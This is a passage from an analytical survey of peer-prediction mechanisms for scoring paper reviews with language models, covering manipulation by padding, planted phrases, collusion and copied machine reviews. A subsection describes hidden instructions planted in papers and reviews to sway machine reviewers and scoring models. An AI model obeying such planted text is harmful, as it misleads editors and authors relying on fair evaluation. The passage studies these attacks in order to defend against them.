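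Machine reviews still have characteristic faults. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined human and machine reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The machine reviews' faults included ignorance of a field's norms, unrealistic demands, and complaints about missing material that the paper plainly included.

Checking that a score ranks human reviews above GPT-4's, and GPT-4's above GPT-3.5's, is therefore no longer a safe way to validate it. If a mechanism still ranked the average human review above the best machine review of 2026, the most likely reason might be that human reviews resemble the human peer's review. The new studies used acceptance decisions, surveys and expert opinion, so they don't show how GPPM or GEM would rank current reviews. A better test would use papers with known errors and check whether reviews that find the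 errors score higher than reviews that miss them.

### The reviewer who alone spots a flaw

Such a test may have trouble with a reviewer who finds an error that everyone else missed. That review is the most useful one of the paper, but it may be the worst at predicting the others.

Suppose one paper in ten has a serious flaw, and a careful reviewer notices it 20% of the time and never reports a flaw that isn't there. A peer then reports a flaw on 2% of papers. If a reviewer reports one, the chance that her peer does too rises to 20%. The table shows the score, in nats, of a reviewer who has found a flaw. The score is the pointwise mutual information between her report and her peer's. The averages use her belief that the peer has a 20% chance of finding the flaw.

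| What she does | The peer reports the flaw | The peer doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw | +2.30 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Keeps quiet | −0.20 | +0.004 | −0.04 |

Reporting the flaw earns the reviewer a clearly higher score on average, so the objection that peer prediction always punishes dissent is wrong. The large reward for a rare agreement makes up for the times when nobody agrees. But four times out of five, she gets a lower score than if she had kept quiet. If the conference gives an award to everyone with a positive score, she wins it 80% of the time by keeping quiet and only 20% of the time by reporting the flaw.

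Using more peers makes the result fairer. With three peers, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them found the flaw, and one is enough to make her average score positive. But most papers at ICLR 2020 had about three reviews in total, so a reviewer there would have had two peers.

The harder the flaw is to see, the worse she does. Suppose she knows that only 2% of her peers would notice it, perhaps because seeing it requires knowledge of another field. If the predictor can infer this from her description, its forecast for the peer stays at 2%, and she earns nothing for the discovery. If the predictor treats the flaw like any other and forecasts 20%, she loses 0.15 nats on average by reporting it and almost nothing by staying quiet. Like the economist on Miller and colleagues' interdisciplinary panel, she has information about her peers that the predictor lacks.

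If her report points out that a proof is wrong, a real predictor may also raise the probability that the peer criticises the paper's soundness and recommends rejection. It would then assign lower probability to the words of a peer who missed the error and praised the proof, which would lower her score. In the example from ICLR 2020, the human reviewer who recognised a textbook exercise would lose points if the peer admired the theory.

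The same-source test penalizes a reviewer less for reporting an error in a proof that her peers missed, because disagreeing about the proof lowers her score only a little as long as both reviews describe the paper in detail. Robertson and Koyejo note that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and that a minority view need not score lower. But finding the error doesn't raise her score either.

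A peer-based score can penalize a reviewer for being the only one to mention a serious flaw, and no adjustment to the predictor solves this. A model judge or a senior reviewer has to check her claim, which takes much less work than reviewing the whole paper again. An editor could pay for ordinary reviews with a peer-based score and add a separate reward for any serious flaw that the check confirms. The reward would need to be large enough to make up for the points the reviewer expects to lose by reporting the flaw alone.

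## Padding, paraphrase and planted patterns

Under GEM, a reviewer can try to raise her score by changing the wording of her review instead of evaluating the paper more carefully. One model rewrites her review as a list of judgments, so padding raises her score if the model turns empty sentences into judgments. Another model predicts the peer's list from hers, so rephrasing helps if some wordings lead to better predictions than others. She can also make the two reviews overlap more by adding true details that the peer is likely to mention, or by planting a phrase that the peer also plants.

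Padding and rephrasing add no information about the peer's report, so they couldn't raise a reviewer's expected score if the predictor were perfect. With an imperfect predictor, they can raise it by at most the predictor's error on honest reviews.

### Padding and rephrasing

Xu and colleagues tested such tricks on human reviews of the 300 papers from ICLR 2023. They told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to each rephrase the reviews in more fluent language while keeping the structure and content. To pad the reviews, they added stock sentences to the start of each section, such as one announcing that the section would discuss strengths and weaknesses. They borrowed the idea from a 2023 experiment in which padding had also swayed human graders.

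The table shows how far each trick moved the average score, in standard deviations. The last two rows come from a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o as the rewriting model.

| Score | GPT-4o rephrases | Llama 3.1 rephrases | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| GEM | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| GEM, Llama 3.2 rewriting | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
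| GEM-S, Llama 3.2 rewriting | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.11 |

The gains in the judge's scores are small but take the reviewer no effort. A rise of 0.19 standard deviations would move a reviewer from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. On Yelp reviews, rephrasing raised the judge's scores by 0.30 and 0.45, perhaps because restaurant reviews start out less polished. GEM's scores there changed by at most about 0.02.

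Xu and colleagues write that GEM and GEM-S were the only scores that didn't rise significantly after any of the three tricks. But BLEU, an old measure of word overlap, didn't rise either. It fell by almost one standard deviation when a model rephrased the review, because paraphrase removes the shared words that BLEU counts. A useless score can therefore pass this test, but GEM's result means more because GEM fell further when reviews lost real content, by 0.40 after the researchers deleted every other sentence.

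The researchers also fine-tuned the predictor on reviews of 1,000 other papers. Rephrasing a review then lowered GEM by only 0.01, but deleting every other sentence also lowered it by only 0.16. The fine-tuned predictor seems to have become less responsive to changes of every kind, including those an editor cares about.

### What the rewriting model deletes

Xu and colleagues tested whether the rewriting step protects GEM by leaving it out, but a mistake in the published results makes them unusable. The version without rewriting has the same three values, −0.123, −0.126 and 0.020, for the three kinds of damage and for the three tricks. The appendix repeats the values with identical confidence intervals, so one set must be a copy of the other. If the values belong to the tricks, padding raised the raw score slightly and rephrasing lowered it.

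The repeat with Llama 3.2 rewriting the reviews is better evidence. Padding raised GEM by 0.14, more than it had raised the judge's grades. Deleting every other sentence lowered this version of GEM by 0.57, so if the effects are additive, a reviewer who left out half her review could recover about a quarter of the loss with filler.

Despite its name in the paper, the padding had some meaning, because it included a one-line summary of each review's strengths and weaknesses, written by GPT-4o. The rewriting prompt calls for a separate line for each evaluation but has no instruction to drop repeats. A weaker model may therefore list the same points twice, or turn a promise to evaluate the novelty into a judgment about novelty. GPT-4o presumably left out most of this material.

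Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 also raised the scores when Llama 3.2 did the rewriting, but rephrasing by GPT-4o lowered them. A reviewer might therefore gain by using a chatbot related to the rewriting model. The change between the two experiments can't be due to the predictor, which was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in both.

GEM's resistance to padding therefore depends on how well the rewriting model identifies judgments. Stronger models should do this better, and Xu and colleagues expect GEM to improve with them. But a reviewer could also pad with sentences that even a strong model would keep, such as praise for clear writing or a request for more baselines. An accurate predictor would not reward these on average, for the same reason that writing "good" without reading scored below a blank report in the first example. A predictor that overrates stock remarks would reward them. The padding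 test did not include such remarks.

### Stronger manipulations in 2026

In their 2026 comparison, Xu and colleagues tried six manipulations on summaries, answers to questions and reviews, including reviews from ICLR 2026. A model rephrased the text or made it more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme, or the researchers added filler. Not every manipulation suited every dataset, which left 30 tests. A score failed a test if the manipulation raised it significantly. The table also shows how often each score did not fall when the researchers damaged the text.

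| Score | Rose after manipulation (of 30) | Didn't fall after damage (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| Same-source test | 0 | 15 |
| Same-source test on single statements | 0 | 3 |
| Four model judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |

Five of GEM's seven failures came from the ICLR 2026 reviews, where every manipulation except filler raised the score. Making the reviews kinder and making them harsher both raised it. The two changes can't both have brought the reviews closer to the peers' opinions, so the gain probably came from having a model rewrite the text at all.

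Simple rephrasing had not raised GEM in the earlier experiment. The new prompt also let the model reorganize the review, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this made the review easier to match with the peer's. The gain was only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.17 with GPT-5-mini.

The same-source test's perfect record is less impressive given its 15 failures on damaged text, because a score that hardly reacts to anything is hard to raise. The version that works on single statements did well on both counts. A model splits the peer's report into separate claims, and the critic decides whether the scored text supports each one. The critic does the same with claims from a report on a different item, and the score is the difference between the two results. A vague remark that supports claims about any paper doesn't raise the score, because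 it adds equally to both results.

The model's task seems to matter more than the choice of model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it gave higher grades after manipulation in 20 of the 30 tests, but it resisted the manipulation in all 30 when it only had to decide what supported what.

These results do not rule out small gains from manipulation. A test counted as passed if the score did not rise significantly, and the researchers used about 200 texts per setting where the dataset was large enough. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the critic's answers, the splitting into statements and the choice of comparison report can hide effects. The researchers also fixed the manipulations in advance and did not adjust them after seeing the scores.

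### The same pattern in both texts

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo tried cruder changes on summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped the case of letters, imposed a standard format, added constant padding, or inserted markers. The table gives each method's AUC for telling faithful summaries from bad ones, with the change in the average score in brackets.

| Change to the summaries | Mutual information, as in GEM | GPPM | Same-source test | Judge that sees the post |
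|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Flipped case | 0.62 (−0.03) | 0.56 (−0.01) | 0.71 (+0.07) | 0.52 (−0.11) |
| Standard format | 0.58 (+0.46) | 0.58 (+0.23) | 0.75 (+0.08) | 0.54 (0.00) |
| Constant padding | 0.61 (+0.20) | 0.60 (+0.08) | 0.76 (+0.03) | 0.54 (−0.06) |
| Planted markers | 0.55 (+0.21) | 0.61 (+0.97) | 0.72 (+0.11) | 0.51 (−0.34) |

Robertson and Koyejo emphasize that only the same-source test kept an AUC above 0.70 after every change, but it was also the only method that started above 0.70. It is fairer to compare how much of its lead over random guessing each method kept. Averaged over the four changes, the same-source test kept 85% of its lead, GPPM 63%, and the mutual information score 49%. With planted markers alone, the same-source test kept 79% and GPPM 78%.

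GPPM's score rose by 0.97 and the same-source test's by 0.11, but these rises can't be compared directly because the two scores have different scales. The published table gives the same margin of error, 0.05, for all 20 score changes, which is implausible for scores that differ this much. Adding markers to a peer's text should normally lower its total log probability, because each added token contributes a negative number. The rise therefore suggests that Robertson and Koyejo averaged over tokens, whereas Lu and colleagues' GPPM uses the total. With an average, any predictable filler raises the score.

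Two further features of the experiment limit how far it counts against GPPM and GEM. Robertson and Koyejo describe no rewriting step, although Lu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both rely on one. A model that lists only the judgments in a text would probably drop markers and padding. Robertson and Koyejo also seem to have changed every summary, including the peer's, since they describe the changes as ways of making the texts more uniform.

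Planting a rare marker in a review raises the expected GEM score only if the peer is likely enough to use it too, which takes an agreement between reviewers or a shared source for their text. Suppose a marker appears in one review in a million, and the predictor raises that probability to one half when the scored review contains the marker. If the peer's review contains it too, the score rises by ln 500,000, or 13.1 nats. If it doesn't, the score falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the predictor has halved the probability of a review without the marker.

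The same-source test partly cancels the effect of a marker that everybody uses, because the marker also appears in the pairs about different posts. A critic that mistakes the marker for a shared detail will label more of those pairs "same" and lose some of what it gained on pairs about the same post. GEM has no such check, because it compares the forecast given the review with a forecast given no review, and the blank that replaces the review contains no marker.

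An editor could instead compare the model's forecast given a review with its forecast given another review by the same reviewer, on a different paper. The reviewer's habitual phrases would then raise both forecasts equally. But the reviewer would also have a small reason to make the other review misleading.

### True details that help nobody

Instead of using filler, a reviewer could copy facts from the paper, such as the datasets it uses, the number of layers in its network, and the figures from its main results table. These details are true and specific to the paper, but the authors learn nothing from them. None of the experiments above tested this. The filler in the 2026 comparison had no content, and the patterns in Robertson and Koyejo's experiment were unrelated to the posts.

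The details can earn more than a verdict. Suppose every paper uses one of 20 equally common datasets, and peers name the dataset in 30% of their reviews. Naming it carries 0.3 × ln 20 = 0.90 nats of information about the peer's report. In the original example, a verdict that was right 80% of the time carried 0.066 nats. Naming the dataset, which takes seconds, would therefore earn nearly 14 times as much as a verdict that takes hours to reach.

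The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares a reviewer's whole signal with altered versions of it. An ordinary review is already an altered version, because the reviewer leaves out most of what she learned, such as the name of the dataset, which the authors already know. Adding the name moves her report closer to her full signal, so her score can rise without violating the inequality.

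If the reviewer returns to the paper for more facts, the inequality doesn't apply, because it covers only changes that use no new information. The theory counts this as making more effort and learning more. It gives value to any information that helps predict the peer, so it can't distinguish useful information from useless information.

Robertson and Koyejo concede that their measure generally can't stop people from adding spurious patterns that obscure real differences. Their critic is particularly vulnerable to factual detail, because its prompt lists shared specific details, facts and entities first among the things to consider.

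The ceiling on the same-source score limits how much a reviewer can gain by listing facts. Human reviews of ICLR papers scored about 0.08 lower on average than faithful machine reviews, so a human who listed facts as thoroughly as a machine might gain about that much. But a reviewer who had read only the setup and the results table could probably get the same score.

GEM is better protected, because its rewriting step would remove the dataset's name before scoring. The reviewer would have to phrase her facts as judgments, for example by praising the paper for including an ablation study (a test that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter). She could do this after only glancing at the section headings, and a model that keeps evaluations would probably keep the remark. The single-statement version of the same-source test has no such filter, so if the peer summarises the paper's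 setup, copied facts will support the peer's claims about it.

The closest evidence comes from reviews that a model wrote from the abstract alone, which are accurate about the paper but show no close reading. When such reviews replaced human ones, GEM fell slightly on ICLR 2023 papers. On ICLR 2026 papers, the single-statement test fell significantly but GEM didn't. Model judges often gave higher grades to the worse text. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its grades by 1.18 standard deviations when answers to medical questions were replaced by ones written from weak context.

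A researcher could easily test the effect of padding by adding ten facts from the results section to each of several hundred real reviews, changing nothing else, and scoring both versions. If the longer reviews scored clearly higher, a conference that paid reviewers by score would soon receive reviews full of such facts.

### Hidden instructions

A reviewer can also put instructions to the scoring model in the review. Authors have already tried this on reviewers who use language models. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on a preprint server contained hidden instructions to language models to give favourable reviews.

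Machine reviewers often fail to notice such text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) took 50 rejected papers, most of them first submitted to ICLR 2025, and added text meant to sway machine reviewers. One of the systems it tested detected the text in eight papers. In most of those, the system treated the text as a severe ethical violation, and in the rest as an accidental inclusion that the authors should remove.

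The effect of a hidden instruction depends on what the scoring model outputs. A judge outputs a grade, so an instruction it follows changes the grade directly. Wu and Hartline raised a direct judge's grades this way. The predictor in GPPM or GEM only assigns probabilities to the words of a peer's existing review. A hidden instruction would have to make those particular words more likely, and its writer doesn't know what they are.

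The rewriting model produces text, so an instruction planted in a review could get it to add judgments to the list the predictor receives. The added judgments would still have to match the peer's to earn anything. An editor who uses rewriting to remove padding therefore also gives reviewers a model they can try to manipulate.

In the same-source test, an instruction to answer "same" every time would earn nothing, because a critic whose answer never changes gives every reviewer a score of zero. Lu and colleagues' Judgment method lacks this safeguard because it doesn't subtract ratings for an unrelated review.

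Converting every review to plain visible text before scoring stops instructions that depend on tiny or white letters. It doesn't stop an instruction in the middle of a long review, where a person would skim past it. A separate model can search for these instructions, but if it does no better than the system that found 8 in 50, most will get through. A conference can still discourage them by punishing the reviewers it catches, because a planted instruction, unlike padding, is evidence of intent.

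### What an editor can do

The best-tested defence is to have a strong model rewrite every review. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, padding that would have raised GEM lowered it slightly. But along with the copied facts, the rewriting also removes the specific objections that make a review useful.

Adding the results section to the synopsis would also stop reviewers from earning a reward for copying results. But GEM's theory treats two reviews as independent given the paper, so if a perfect predictor had the full paper in its prompt, no review would improve its predictions and every reviewer would score zero. Real predictors can't work out everything that follows from a paper, so reviewers could still earn a reward for what the predictor misses. That reward would shrink as predictors improve, and the editor would have to stop adding to the synopsis before the reward disappeared.

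A length limit works against padding with empty sentences, but it could make padding with copied facts worse. If naming a dataset scores higher than giving a verdict, a reviewer with 300 words will drop the verdict first.

The editor can also keep a reviewer from influencing what she is scored on. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) does this for sources that a language model combines into a summary. It scores each source on a set of claims that depends only on the question and the other sources, so a source can't select the claims or tailor its content to them. Every other source can support a claim, contradict it or take no position.

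In a version for reviews, a model would extract claims from the other reviewers' reports, and the editor would score each reviewer by whether her review agreed with them. Claims that only she made would earn nothing, so she couldn't raise her score by inventing points. She could still raise it by guessing which facts the others would mention. A real flaw that only she found would also earn nothing, so the design would need the separate reward for confirmed flaws.

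Keeping the scoring model secret would make the other tricks harder to tune. A reviewer who knew that a conference used a small open model as its predictor could test many versions of her review on it and submit the one that scored highest. An editor could instead collect the reviews first and then draw the predictor at random from several model families. The random draw won't help much if wording tuned to one model also works well on the others, which is an open question.

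None of the published tests includes an opponent who repeatedly revises a review in response to its score. Xu and colleagues list this as future work. Their bound limits the gain from a manipulation to twice the estimation error, but the error has to be small on manipulated texts as well as honest ones, and such an opponent would search for texts where it is large. An editor could run this search before paying anyone, by letting a strong model revise a few hundred old reviews for a higher score without access to the papers. Any gain would have to come from the wording, because the model would have no new information to add.

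## When reviewers coordinate or use the same model

Every guarantee so far depends on how the other reviewer behaves. Under GPPM, a careful and honest reviewer gets close to the highest possible score only if the other reviewer has also read the paper carefully, reported honestly and written independently. If the two reviewers agree beforehand on what to write, or both paste in the output of the same chatbot, they can score well without either of them reading the paper.

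### Stock text under GPPM

GPPM scores a reviewer by the log probability of her peer's report, so her score is highest when that report is short and predictable. Suppose an honest review raises the log probability of a 300-token peer report from −360 to −340, so the honest reviewer scores −340. Two other reviewers both submit the sentence "The paper is clearly written and the results are sound", which is about ten tokens. With one copy in the prompt, the predictor might give each token of the other copy a probability of 0.9. Each would then score 10 × ln 0.9, or about −1.

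At $4 per nat, the rate in the earlier payment example, the editor has to add $1,440 so that a reviewer who scores −360 doesn't owe money. The honest reviewer then receives $80, and the two who used the stock sentence receive about $1,436 each.

A reviewer gains nothing by shortening her own report, because its length affects only her peer's score. But if she expects her peer to submit the stock sentence, she can hardly do better than submit it too, and reading the paper would take effort without earning her more. Both reviewers submitting the stock sentence is therefore an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues' mechanism had the same problem when two reviewers always wrote "good", but there the gain was only 0.24 nats. Reviewers may not need to talk to each other to coordinate, since they could all start writing one-line reviews once they hear that these score well.

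A minimum length doesn't solve the problem. Two copies of an agreed 300-token text would still score about −32 at the same probability per token. Averaging over tokens doesn't help either, because the stock sentence averages −0.1 per token and the honest pair averages −1.1. Rewriting the reviews as judgments would turn the stock sentence into two short lines that are just as easy to predict.

### Unlikely phrases under GEM

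GEM's subtraction removes most of this gain. If each token of the stock sentence already had a probability of 0.3 without the review, the sentence scores only 10 × ln(0.9/0.3), or 11 nats. GPT-4o's reviews averaged 20.1 nats with the larger predictor, so the trick no longer helps much.

Reviewers who want to cheat GEM should instead agree on a phrase that the predictor doesn't expect. Suppose both include the same 20 tokens of nonsense, and seeing one copy raises the probability of each token in the other from 0.001 to 0.9. Each reviewer gains

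20 × ln(0.9/0.001) = 20 × 6.80 = 136 nats.

A phrase with an initial probability of 0.0001 per token would gain 182 nats. The gain would still be large if the predictor needed a few tokens to detect the repetition. If it gave each of the first three tokens a probability of 0.05, the original phrase would gain 127 nats.

A reviewer risks very little by including the phrase. At a probability of 0.9 per token, the predictor gives the whole phrase a probability of about 0.12, so her score falls by only about 0.13 nats if her peer doesn't use it. Including it raises her score on average if the chance that her peer is part of the scheme is above roughly one in a thousand. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine learning conference ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026. If a conference of that size assigned papers at random, a group of about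 20 people could raise their scores on average by putting the phrase in every review. Real conferences match papers to expertise, so colleagues in a small field would review the same papers much more often.

Reviewers can also share one review. If one reads the paper and both submit the same 300 tokens, the log probability rises from −360 to about −32, a gain of 328 nats. A search for duplicates would catch this, but the second reviewer could have a model reword her copy. GEM's rewriting step would then put both versions into the same standard style and restore much of the match.

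### Phrases that change with the paper

If every reviewer uses the same phrase on every paper, finding it in one review doesn't help predict the next, and the true mutual information is zero. A correct score would subtract the log probability of the phrase among these reviewers, which is ln 1, or zero. But the language model's estimate of the phrase's probability without seeing the review comes from its training text, where the phrase is rare, so it stays at 0.001 per token even after the whole conference has adopted the phrase. Qiu and colleagues' result that honesty has the highest payoff of any equilibrium doesn't apply here, because it requires a predictor that adapts to the participants' strategies.

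Comparing each review with reviews of other papers, as the same-source test and Correlated Agreement do, removes the benefit of using the same phrase in every review. But reviewers can get around this by tying the phrase to the paper. Suppose they agree on ten phrases and, without opening the paper, choose one by the last digit of its submission number. Two reviews of the same paper then always share a phrase, while reviews of different papers share one only 10% of the time. The same-source score is 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, above the 0.818 average for human reviews of ICLR papers. GEM still gives each reviewer 136 nats.

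The phrases in this example carry real information, because each narrows down which paper the review is about. The true mutual information is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so even an editor with a perfect predictor would pay 35 times as much for the phrase as for the 0.066-nat verdict in the original example. Adding the submission number to the synopsis wouldn't help an ordinary predictor, because it doesn't know which phrase goes with which digit. The guarantee in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* covers only reviewers who alter their own signals without sharing a source of randomness. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that reviewers could add unhelpful item-specific overlap, but they didn't test this.

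Rewriting the reviews would remove nonsense phrases, but reviewers could still agree on ten odd judgments, such as a complaint that the paper ignores control theory from the 1960s. If the complaint has 12 tokens after rewriting, and each token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.9, it adds 35 nats to the score, which is more than the average total for a GPT-4o review. The rewriting might help these reviewers, because they could word the complaint differently and the model would standardise it. An author who reads the review would probably notice that the complaint makes no sense, so the reviewers are least likely to be caught where nobody reads the reviews closely.

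### When several participants lie

Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover one participant deviating at a time, and that collusion needs further research. The closest evidence is their test with four copies of Llama, where the lying copies outscored the honest ones once half the group was lying and Mistral 7B was the predictor.

The liars received the same instructions to deceive but had no joint plan. With two liars and two honest copies, every participant has one peer of its own kind and two of the other, so similarity alone favours neither side unless the lies are more alike than the honest answers. With three liars, each liar has two similar peers and the honest copy has none. SmolLM-360M favoured the honest copies even in an evenly split group, so it must have been detecting more than which side was in the majority.

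Qiu and colleagues didn't test liars who had agreed on the same false answer to each question, though such liars would probably have done better. They suggest aiming for a guarantee like those in Byzantine fault tolerance, the branch of computer science concerned with how many faulty or malicious machines a network can tolerate.

### Reviews written by the same model

Reviewers who paste in reviews from the same model coordinate without meaning to. Separate runs of a model share habits, such as asking for more ablation studies, and may also share mistakes, such as misreading the same table. The habits appear in reviews of every paper, so comparing with reviews of other papers largely cancels them out. A shared misreading appears only in reviews of the paper with that table, so it raises the reviewers' scores as real shared knowledge would.

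GEM needs peer reports that contain original information from people, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. If every reviewer submitted a review by GPT-4o, they write, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

Copying a model's review can become the better choice well before every reviewer does it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, human reviews scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-4's under GSPPM when the peer report was human. GPT-4's review should score higher when the peer report also comes from GPT-4. If it scores d points higher in that case, and a share s of peers submit GPT-4's reviews, copying scores higher on average when s × d > (1 − s) × 5.4.

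| Lead of a model's review over a human's, when the peer used the model too | Share of model-written reviews at which copying scores higher |
|---|---|
| 5.4 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 35% |
| 20 points | 21% |
| 40 points | 12% |

None of the experiments described here measured this lead. The table also ignores the effort that copying saves, which makes it attractive even earlier.

Estimates of how many reviews are already model-written vary a lot. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Pangram Labs' EditLens classified 24% as fully model-written, 32% as human reviews refined by a model, and 44% as human. Sem-Detect, which looks at a review's content, gave 5%, 61% and 34%. Nobody knows the correct labels. If the lead in the table is 20 points, a reviewer would already gain by copying if 24% of reviews were fully model-written,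 but not if 5% were.

Kim and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 comparing two policies on language models. One banned them, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Pangram's detector classified 52.2% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

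These figures probably overstate how often a model supplied the opinions. The most common use in the survey, at 73.8%, was polishing the reviewer's own text, and GEM's rewriting step should remove most of the effect of polishing. Average paper scores were almost the same under the two policies (3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale), which is reassuring, but reviewers of the same paper can become more alike without changing the average.

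ICML's method of catching rule-breakers can also affect peer prediction scores. For papers under the ban, the organizers hid instructions in the PDF that told a language model to include two phrases, picked at random from about 170,000. The phrases turned up in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews, and the organizers desk-rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers. Like the phrases in the ten-phrase scheme, these are tied to the paper. If two reviewers uploaded the same PDF, both reviews could contain the same two phrases, which might add 2 × ln 170,000, or 24 nats, to the score under GEM without rewriting. A conference that uses both hidden phrases and peer prediction should remove the flagged reviews before it scores the rest.

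### Different models make similar mistakes

Reviewers who use different models are less alike than those who share one, but still less independent than people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time on one set of tests. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

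Two newer papers also found that different models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

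The running example shows how much correlated errors could raise a peer-based score. With independent errors, one verdict gives 0.066 nats of information about another. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, the average in the forecasting study, the reviewers agree on 93% of papers and each verdict gives 0.43 nats about the other. That is more than the 0.38 nats that two reviewers with independent errors would score if each were right 95% of the time. Written reviews can differ in many more ways than yes-or-no verdicts or multiple-choice answers, so the effect on text may be smaller.

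### What an editor can do about it

The simplest remedy is to score every review against one of the same paper by someone the editor trusts. Reviewers then gain nothing by agreeing to use the same phrase, and a machine-written review earns credit only for the information it gives about a careful human's opinion. As with spot checks, getting the trusted reviews takes the most work, and this method needs one for every paper.

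Mixing a few trusted reviews into the pool works poorly under GEM. Using a phrase worth 136 nats still benefits a reviewer when 99.8% of peer reports are trusted ones. Mixing works better under the same-source test because its scores have a ceiling. Suppose all the other peers submit only the phrase chosen by submission number, so that a reviewer scores 0.9 against them by doing the same and 0 otherwise. If an honest review scores 0.818 against a trusted one, a reviewer does better by reading the paper once trusted reviews make up more than about half of the peer reports. She could also add the phrase to an honest review, but the editor would still get the review.

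An editor who uses GEM could cap how much any one judgment in the peer's review contributes to the score. The token probabilities show where the gain comes from, so the editor can also look for reviews whose score depends on a single odd sentence. Random assignment of papers makes it harder for friends to review together, but it doesn't help with reviewers who use the same chatbot, because they can produce similar reviews without knowing each other.

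The most developed remedy for that problem is to score reviewers only on what they add to a model's answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) do this for workers who label data in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The organizer has a model label the same items, then applies Correlated Agreement with one added requirement, that the model gave the same answer to the bonus question and the penalty question.

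In the running example, suppose the model is also right 80% of the time, its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, and it gives everyone who asks the same verdict. These are the average scores:

| Pair of reviewers | Correlated Agreement | Comparing only papers with the same model verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the paper | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One reads, one copies the model | 0.18 | 0 |
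| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, copying the model scores as well as reading when the peer is honest, and much better when the peer also copies. With the change, copying earns nothing, because two copiers agree on the penalty question as often as on the bonus question.

Real models vary from run to run, so the organizer's labels don't fully cancel the copiers' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that two sets of labels from the same model were still related after they accounted for a third set. This breaks the condition they need to guarantee protection against every strategy, including reading the item and blending one's own answer with the model's. When the organizer used the same model as the cheaters, the data did meet a weaker condition, which requires people's answers to be more closely related to each other than to the model's. That is enough against workers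 who simply copy the model or guess on some items. If the organizer doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score for each candidate model and keeping the lowest.

The method was tested on real datasets in which simulated cheaters replaced some of the workers. On 10,461 comparisons of two model answers, it distinguished real workers from cheaters with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary Correlated Agreement. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02. The ordinary methods did well when few workers copied a model and got much worse as the share of copiers grew.

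The equivalent for written reviews is to include a model's review in the synopsis. A reviewer then earns little for confirming a serious flaw that the model has already found, even though an editor would want to know that an expert agrees. Reviewers can also still earn a reward by agreeing on a phrase in advance, since the model's review won't contain it.

The method also assumes that the human answers are the ones worth having. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, any agreement that remains among people after accounting for the model's answer may come from shared mistakes, which the score would reward.
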